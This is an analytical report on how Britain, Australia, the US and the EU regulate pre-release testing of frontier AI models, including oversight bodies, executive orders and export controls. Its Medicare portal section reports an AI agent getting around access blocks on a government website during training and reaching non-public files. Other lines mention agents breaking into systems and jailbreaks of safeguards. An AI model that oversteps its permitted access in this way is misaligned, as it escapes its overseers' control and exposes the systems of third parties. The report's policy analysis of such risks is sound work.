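The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from that inquiry, on 18 November. The committee's MPs, who come from three parties, praise AISI's expertise but find that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They list ten gaps, four of which directly concern testing before release.

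One is access, because AISI has no statutory power to see a model and companies decide when, or whether, to show it one. A legal power would remove the disadvantage to a company that volunteers a model when its rivals do not. Its effect would depend heavily on the wording, however, because a company could satisfy a bare right of "access" by letting testers type questions into a chat window, which is often much less than AISI needs.

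The committee also found that no independent body has to verify companies' safety claims. Giving testers access to a model does not guarantee verification, because they can measure its abilities without checking whether the developer's safeguards work as described. AISI, for instance, had access to GPT-5.5 but could not confirm how well OpenAI's final safeguards worked.

A third gap is that a company can launch a frontier model in Britain without first giving a public authority evidence that it is safe. A duty to produce such evidence would shift the burden of proof onto the developer. But it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough, since AISI said in 2024 that testing could not yet give confident assurance of safety. A law could instead require a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable, but someone would still have to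 decide what level of risk is acceptable. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that there is still disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee puts the lack of definitions of harm and acceptable risk at the top of its list.

The last of the four is that AISI has no power to stop a release. If AISI concludes that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release it. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment differs from the company's.

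A power to stop releases requires less scientific certainty than a system of approval, because tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. A regulator could have good grounds to halt a release after a bad result years before anyone could reliably certify a good one. It would have to act before release in the case of open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall the copies. The committee treats the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

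### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI to hold these powers. It attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says the country must protect both. Developers now give AISI information that no law requires them to share, and they would have reason to share less if the same staff could fine them or block a launch. The committee also argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, AISI's job is to supply measurements for that decision.

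Separating AISI from the regulator may not be enough to keep developers talking. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. This fear makes sense if companies expect the regulator to learn whatever AISI learns. A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill to obtain models. But it would be a poor substitute for the informal help AISI also asks for, such as advice from a developer's engineers, because it is much easier to compel a company to hand over a model or a document than to compel it to be candid.

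Parliament could reduce the problem by limiting what AISI passes on to the regulator. For instance, AISI might have to report a finding of serious danger but keep the rest of what it learned in early tests confidential. This would preserve some of the trust that early access depends on, but the regulator would have less evidence than AISI.

The committee does not expect testing law to do everything. It describes five approaches that it thinks may all be necessary:

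- targeted laws against known risks
- a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people who suffer harm
- criminal offences for misusing models
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A general duty to prevent harm would cover dangers nobody had thought to test for, but it might leave developers unsure what to do before a launch. A specific testing rule is clearer but goes out of date faster. The committee says each approach has limits on its own, and it wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

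### The government's reply

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, set out the government's position in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin reports that he said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. He thought having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

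The day before he spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had argued for nearly the opposite. In a speech at the Doha Forum, she called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release, and said she wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that her proposal also covered open-weight models. Her position and Reynolds's are compatible if companies accept the requirement as an international norm without a British statute imposing it.

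Reynolds's argument deserves to be taken seriously because the potential loss is large. The committee itself cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If British organisations could not use the best models, they would lose part of that gain, as well as tools for defending themselves against attackers who have those models. Large developers do sometimes leave a rich market out of a launch. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the European Union, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though that dispute had more to do with data protection than with safety testing.

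How likely a company is to leave depends on what the law requires. The leading American developers already let AISI test some of their models before release. Requiring them to continue would add little cost for them, and the requirement would also bind competitors who do not cooperate. A long compulsory wait before launch or a duty to reveal trade secrets would cost more. A power to block releases would be most likely to make a company hesitate, particularly if it thinks the regulator is unpredictable. Reynolds treated the committee's proposals as one, but his warning is therefore much more persuasive against some of them than against others.

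Under a voluntary system, AISI's early access to unreleased models is more fragile than British customers' access to released ones. A developer could end AISI's access without losing any sales, whereas withdrawing its released models from Britain would mean giving up revenue from customers there. A legal duty could also secure AISI's access more directly than customers' access, provided that the developer stays in the British market.

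Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported cars and medicines, wherever the manufacturer is based. But the committee concedes that the most advanced models mostly come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish open weights. A British regulator would have little power over a developer with no British office or paying customers. A national law would therefore mainly affect companies that already cooperate with AISI, and would have the least effect on some of the developers whose models are hardest to control after release. Dropping the law would not guarantee access to models either, since US export controls could restrict supply.

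Compulsory testing would also need more testers. Metreweli contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because much of that spending goes on chips and buildings. But if a company could not release a product until AISI had finished testing it, any shortage of staff or computing power at AISI would delay the release and increase the pressure to cut tests short.

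The government instead wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that he will seek agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Business Quarter reports that he has also kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks conclude, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no country can act alone. The committee also favours an international convention and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, but it does not want to delay domestic law until one is agreed.

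### The Medicare portal incident

Australia moved towards legislation after an AI agent got into a government website. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, which holds data on the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model obtained no personal details. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since been made public.

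Ministers were angrier about the delay in reporting than about the damage. OpenAI told the government only in September, at least 75 days after the event, in a message to a generic email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Marles called the delay and the intrusion "completely unacceptable", as White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

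A test just before launch would not have prevented this, because the model was a prototype that entered the portal during training. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Both incidents support rules that apply while a company is developing a model, such as limits on what an agent can reach and monitoring of what it does. The British committee also listed controls on training, internal use and containment among its ten gaps.

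The incident also shows a weakness in rules that apply only to products on sale, since this model was not on sale anywhere. Australia proposes to regulate frontier companies that operate in the country. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, so it would presumably count as one, and the duties could then cover what it does with models that Australians cannot yet buy.

### Eighteen recommendations and six duties

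The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Another was to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The reviewers also suggested examining a "failure to prevent" offence, which would presumably make a company liable for not stopping a harm as well as for causing one. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but agreeing to consider a measure does not commit it to adopting that measure.

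On the same day Albanese announced a separate plan for six duties on frontier AI companies, defined as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. Companies would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
2. manage serious risks from their models
3. permit independent evaluations
4. report incidents quickly
5. publish their safety and security frameworks
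6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties. It would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which White describes as a source of technical oversight. Similarly, the British committee wants one body to test and another to enforce. The Australian plan covers some of the committee's ten gaps better than others.

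| Gap identified by the British committee | What Australia announced |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | A duty to manage serious risks, with details to follow |
| Access to models and independent verification | A duty to permit independent evaluations |
| Controls on training and internal use | Security controls throughout development and deployment |
| Safety evidence before release | Published safety frameworks, but no stated duty to prove a model safe first |
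| Incident reporting | A duty to report quickly |
| Power to stop a release | Significant penalties, but no stated power to halt a launch |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No specific duty |
| Liability and redress | Possible criminal-law changes, suggested by the review |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No specific duty |

The largest difference is that the plan as announced includes no power to stop. A company would have to let an evaluator in, and the regulator could punish it for refusing. If the evaluator found something alarming, the company's obligation to act would come from its duty to manage serious risks, and how much that duty requires will depend on the drafting.

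### What Australia has not decided

The Australian government has announced a policy but has not yet published the law. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* says the duties will form part of legislation called the Australian AI Standards. When it announced the policy, the government gave no date for a bill and said more detail would follow further work and consultation. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, says legislation is expected in early 2027. That date is best treated as provisional, and the article's headline wrongly says that Australia has already legislated. A parliamentary committee on AI was due to report by 30 November, and its report could also affect the bill.

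The announcement left open the most important choices about the evaluation duty, including who would pick the evaluator and who would pay. If companies hire their own evaluators, those evaluators will have a reason to please them. If the AI Safety Institute does the work, it will need enough staff and computing power to test every model the law covers. It is also unclear whether evaluation must take place before release, whether evaluators could see a model's internals, or whether the public would see the results. Under a weak rule, a company could "permit independent evaluation" by giving a contractor a few days with a finished product.

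The definition of a frontier company also needs work, because "most technologically advanced" describes a group that changes every few months, and a developer has to know in advance whether it belongs. A compute threshold would be easier to apply, but it could miss a capable model that was trained with less computation.

Incident reporting raises a similar problem, because a deadline could run from when an agent breaks into a system or from when the company finds out. If it runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents badly may have nothing to report for months. But a company could break the law without knowing that anything had happened if the deadline runs from the break-in. Combining a deadline that starts at discovery with a duty to monitor would solve most of this problem, and the proposed security controls might impose that duty.

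The government has not said how large the penalties would be or published an estimate of what compliance would cost, so it is hard to judge whether companies would rather comply, pay the penalties or leave. Australia could eventually provide the best evidence on Reynolds's warning, because it is a smaller market than Britain and is proposing to act first. If the leading developers accept its law and keep selling there, the argument that Britain cannot act alone will look much weaker.

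### The Paris Call

International commitments are looser than the Australian plan. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

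The words "where appropriate" allow a signatory to decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The Paris Call therefore does not provide the access the British committee is asking for, which a developer could not refuse. The promise to share alerts could be more useful, since Australia went without a warning for more than two months, but it has no deadline, so a company could be just as slow again.

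## The United States: security review before release

Most of the developers whose models Britain and Australia want to test are American, so the US government has more practical power over their launches than any other government. No federal law requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. Officials instead rely on developers' voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department and, since June 2026, on a voluntary review led largely by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. But in the same month, the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them for nearly three weeks.

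### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is part of the standards institute NIST. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

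CAISI partly filled the second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

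Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weakened safeguards or none, much as AISI asks them to do in Britain. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff with security clearances can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. A private evaluator would rarely have that information.

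A bad test result has no automatic consequence. NIST expects the agreements to lead to voluntary improvements, so the developer decides whether to fix a problem or delay a launch. Taking part is also voluntary. In June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, while the White House was still pressing Meta to do the same, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

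### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks and other important computer systems. Section 3 deals with new models, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

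1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
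4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to use the model to strengthen their own defences.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and the government used its full 30 days, the partners would get it on 31 March. If they then had it to themselves for three weeks, the public would get it on 21 April.

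Thirty days should be enough for the automated tests and first specialist work in AISI's 2024 scheme, but might not be enough for the further weeks of expert work needed after a large jump in ability. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review could miss risks if it is too short, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if major developers do not take part.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking could fall outside the order. CAISI examines biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The order also does not specify which organisations will do much of the technical work or what resources they will have.

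Developers have some reasons to be cautious about opting in. Because the criteria are classified, they may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. They also had no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would on a federal standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised them to examine the terms that protect their intellectual property before opting in. The Congressional Research Service says that government systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become a target for attackers.

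Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without violating the order. Ropes & Gray warned, however, that participation in voluntary schemes tends to become expected, and that companies that did not take part might face informal pressure.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

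Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. American law can treat a transfer to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Fortune (2026), the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that the directive was so broad that it had to disable both models for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

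The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to the firm, Anthropic thought the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

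Other accounts describe a greater threat. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, the directive reportedly followed a report that Amazon had shared with the administration. The report described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China might get access to the model.

A jailbreak alone is a weak reason to withdraw a model. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a rule against models with known jailbreaks would have kept all of them off the market. The important questions are how much harm the jailbreak makes possible and how easily other people could repeat it. Outsiders could not answer either question when the Commerce Department acted.

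A benchmark of cyber abilities would not have settled the dispute either, because it measures what a model can do, and the dispute was about how well the safeguards would stop people from using those abilities. A review meant to prevent a repeat of June 2026 needs to test safeguards as well as capabilities.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic announced that day that it would start restoring access on 1 July (announcement reproduced in Willison 2026). Customers could use Fable 5 again from that date, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

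### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked for a limited preview first. The company gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

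This was close to the process the executive order describes, in which officials see the model first, then trusted partners, then the public. But agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and both the GPT-5.6 and the Anthropic decisions came before it existed. The two cases show how officials were prepared to act without the framework, but provide little evidence of how it works.

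### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House finalised the framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish the text. Two months later, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

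The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although the executive order does not require this.

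### The request to test before Britain

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It said it did so "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It also wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

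The security argument has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each extra organisation with access adds a small risk of a leak, and a government would want to repair its own systems first. But Britain is a close intelligence ally and uses much of the same software. AISI might also find a problem that American testers had missed, and delaying its access would leave the developer less time to fix it before launch.

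The request came at a bad time for AISI. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which relays that report, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

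The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it matters to the British debate about making testing compulsory. AISI's early access depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government. A British law could require a developer to hand over a model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't stop the American government from telling the developer to wait, and the developer might then have to delay its British launch.

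### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. In that view, OpenAI's agreement to a limited preview two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

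The timing makes this plausible. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a 12-day delay. It also did not present the delay as its own choice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news".

Two decisions in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, however, and the government faced a real problem. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of rules. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria or reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether the controls were a response to danger or part of that dispute.

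An ordinary licensing system would have protected developers better. A licensing authority usually publishes its requirements, gives reasons for refusing an application and allows an appeal. Executive Order 14409 offers none of this, and under its closing provisions it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Ordinary licensing would also have protected the public better, because every developer would need a licence. Under the order, a company willing to risk the government's displeasure could release a model that no official had tested.

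Speed is the best argument for the administration's approach. The order gave officials 60 days to produce a framework, and they finished it roughly on time, while Britain still has no bill. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. A threshold that Congress wrote into law could be out of date before it took effect, but the NSA's director can change one at any time.

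There are also good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train on any tasks that became public, and some tasks might reveal software flaws that the government knows about but attackers do not. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also aim to score just below it.

None of these reasons applies to the review procedure. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long a review may last, what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner and how a developer can object, without revealing any test questions.

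The procedure matters because the choice of trusted partners can favor some organizations over their rivals. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can repair its systems sooner and may also gain a commercial advantage. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that secretly gives early access to the Republican National Committee before an election, but not to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but without public criteria it would be hard to detect.

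The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having assessments done by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI developers. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

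These centres would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they would be less likely to challenge a decision the department badly wanted. An extra assessor would also take up some of the 30 days.

The government also wants to use these models itself. Three days after the executive order, Trump directed national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Early access therefore helps agencies that want to use a model as well as those checking its safety.

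### How independent is CAISI?

A civilian testing centre that published its findings would be a useful check on a secret review. CAISI was better placed to provide that check a few years ago. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from its name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a continued commitment to standards, with the emphasis moving from safety to secure innovation.

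On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks among its duties. Another is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A body with both duties could find it awkward to publish evidence against an American model if a foreign regulator might use that evidence to restrict it.

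In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and NIST published the joint results with AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

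The centre has therefore continued to publish results on at least some Chinese models. If it publishes nothing comparable on the leading American ones, the public will learn more about competitors to American products than about the models most Americans use. The published results would also look more favourable to American industry than the centre's full findings, even if every report were accurate.

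*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and NIST's head now also serves as acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer finds its work useful.

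Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits a report by The Information, relayed in October by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

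Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue, according to the Associated Press, that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because testers who work near the people who decide on a release can give them results faster, but those people may also find it easier to influence what the testers write.

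Bogen judges independence by who controls the testing and the findings, a test that applies to governments as well as developers. CAISI takes no fee from the companies it tests, but it depends on the administration for its budget, its leadership and apparently its permission to publish. The NSA's director answers to the president. If CAISI's staff do too, the government loses a second opinion from people with some distance from the decision.

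Some members of Congress want a stronger centre. On 13 October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs Trump's AI task force. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators asked for the centre to have a sufficient budget and enough technical experts, and for both it and the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently. They also want qualified private testers to add to the government's work.

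### What Congress could put into law

More funding alone would not determine who may stop a release or on what grounds. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. Members have introduced several bills, and some states already require developers to hire private auditors.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make federal testing compulsory for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more access than the executive order guarantees. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at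 least $1 million a day.

The bill would bar deployment only by developers that do not take part, so a developer that cooperated fully would meet the condition for deployment even if it received an alarming report. The Energy Department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, which could later add a power to refuse release. Like any compute threshold, the bill's trigger could miss a capable model trained with less computation.

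The Center for American Progress focuses instead on the power to stop a release. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. It describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

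Amodei's outline is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with danger before release. A review tied to public release would have come too late for both the Medicare portal and the Hugging Face incidents. But officials with power over training would also need to understand a company's research while it was under way, and CAISI would struggle to do that on $10 million a year. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor.

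| | What triggers it | Who tests | Power to block | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | None, though officials used export controls separately | Creates no enforceable rights |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | Bars deployment by developers that do not take part | No special appeal procedure |
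| Center for American Progress | A risk serious enough for the president to act | Left open | Temporary restriction of a model | Judicial review, and possibly an override by Congress |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier development, including the use of a much stronger model to build the next | Outside evaluators, some inside the companies | Government may block risky training | Left open |

Anthropic had already accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In a statement on the June controls, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A process is unlikely to meet that standard unless developers can challenge its decisions.

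An appeal would have to be fast to be useful. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and an ordinary federal lawsuit can take months or years. Congress could make an emergency block expire after a week or two unless officials gave a judge their reasons for extending it. Some of the evidence would be classified, but American judges already examine secret evidence in private in certain national security cases. The government could then act within hours on a serious threat, and a developer would not have to depend on the officials who imposed the block to admit a mistake.

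## The European Union: product certification, sandboxes and powers over general-purpose models

Unlike Britain, Australia and the United States, the European Union already has a law that obliges companies to test some kinds of AI and lets a public authority take a model off the market. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has two tracks. The first covers AI systems with a defined use, such as software that ranks job applicants, which need a conformity assessment before sale. The second covers general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them and answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. No public laboratory routinely examines systems before launch under either track, whereas AISI does so in Britain.

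The first track has not started. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed it. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
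| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules mostly exempt systems already on sale when the rules start to apply. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Software makers change their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

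### How a recruitment tool passes its assessment

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI is usually high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from this classification if it performs only a minor task, but one that profiles people, such as a tool that scores job applicants, is always high-risk.

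Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to translate the Act's requirements into questions for the makers of an AI recruitment tool (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). Their example tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numbers, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name.

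The provider starts with risk management, listing the ways the tool could harm people, such as scoring women lower because of career breaks, misreading foreign qualifications, or leading busy recruiters to accept the shortlist without considering other applicants. It estimates how likely and serious each harm is, takes measures against it, and repeats the exercise for as long as the tool is in use. It also has to check that its training and test data represent the people who will apply.

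Next, the Act requires the provider to test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. For instance, the provider might decide that the shortlist must include at least 90% of the men and 90% of the women whom experienced recruiters would have interviewed, and that the two rates may differ by no more than three percentage points. A tool that shortlisted 92% of these men and 87% of these women would miss both thresholds, because the rate for women is below 90% and the gap is five points.

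Fixing the pass mark before testing stops a company from choosing whichever figure looks best afterwards, but the company still sets the mark. If it had chosen 85% and a gap of six points, the same tool would have passed, and the company would only have had to defend those figures as appropriate. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reviewed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that EU rules make providers do much of the testing but largely let them decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

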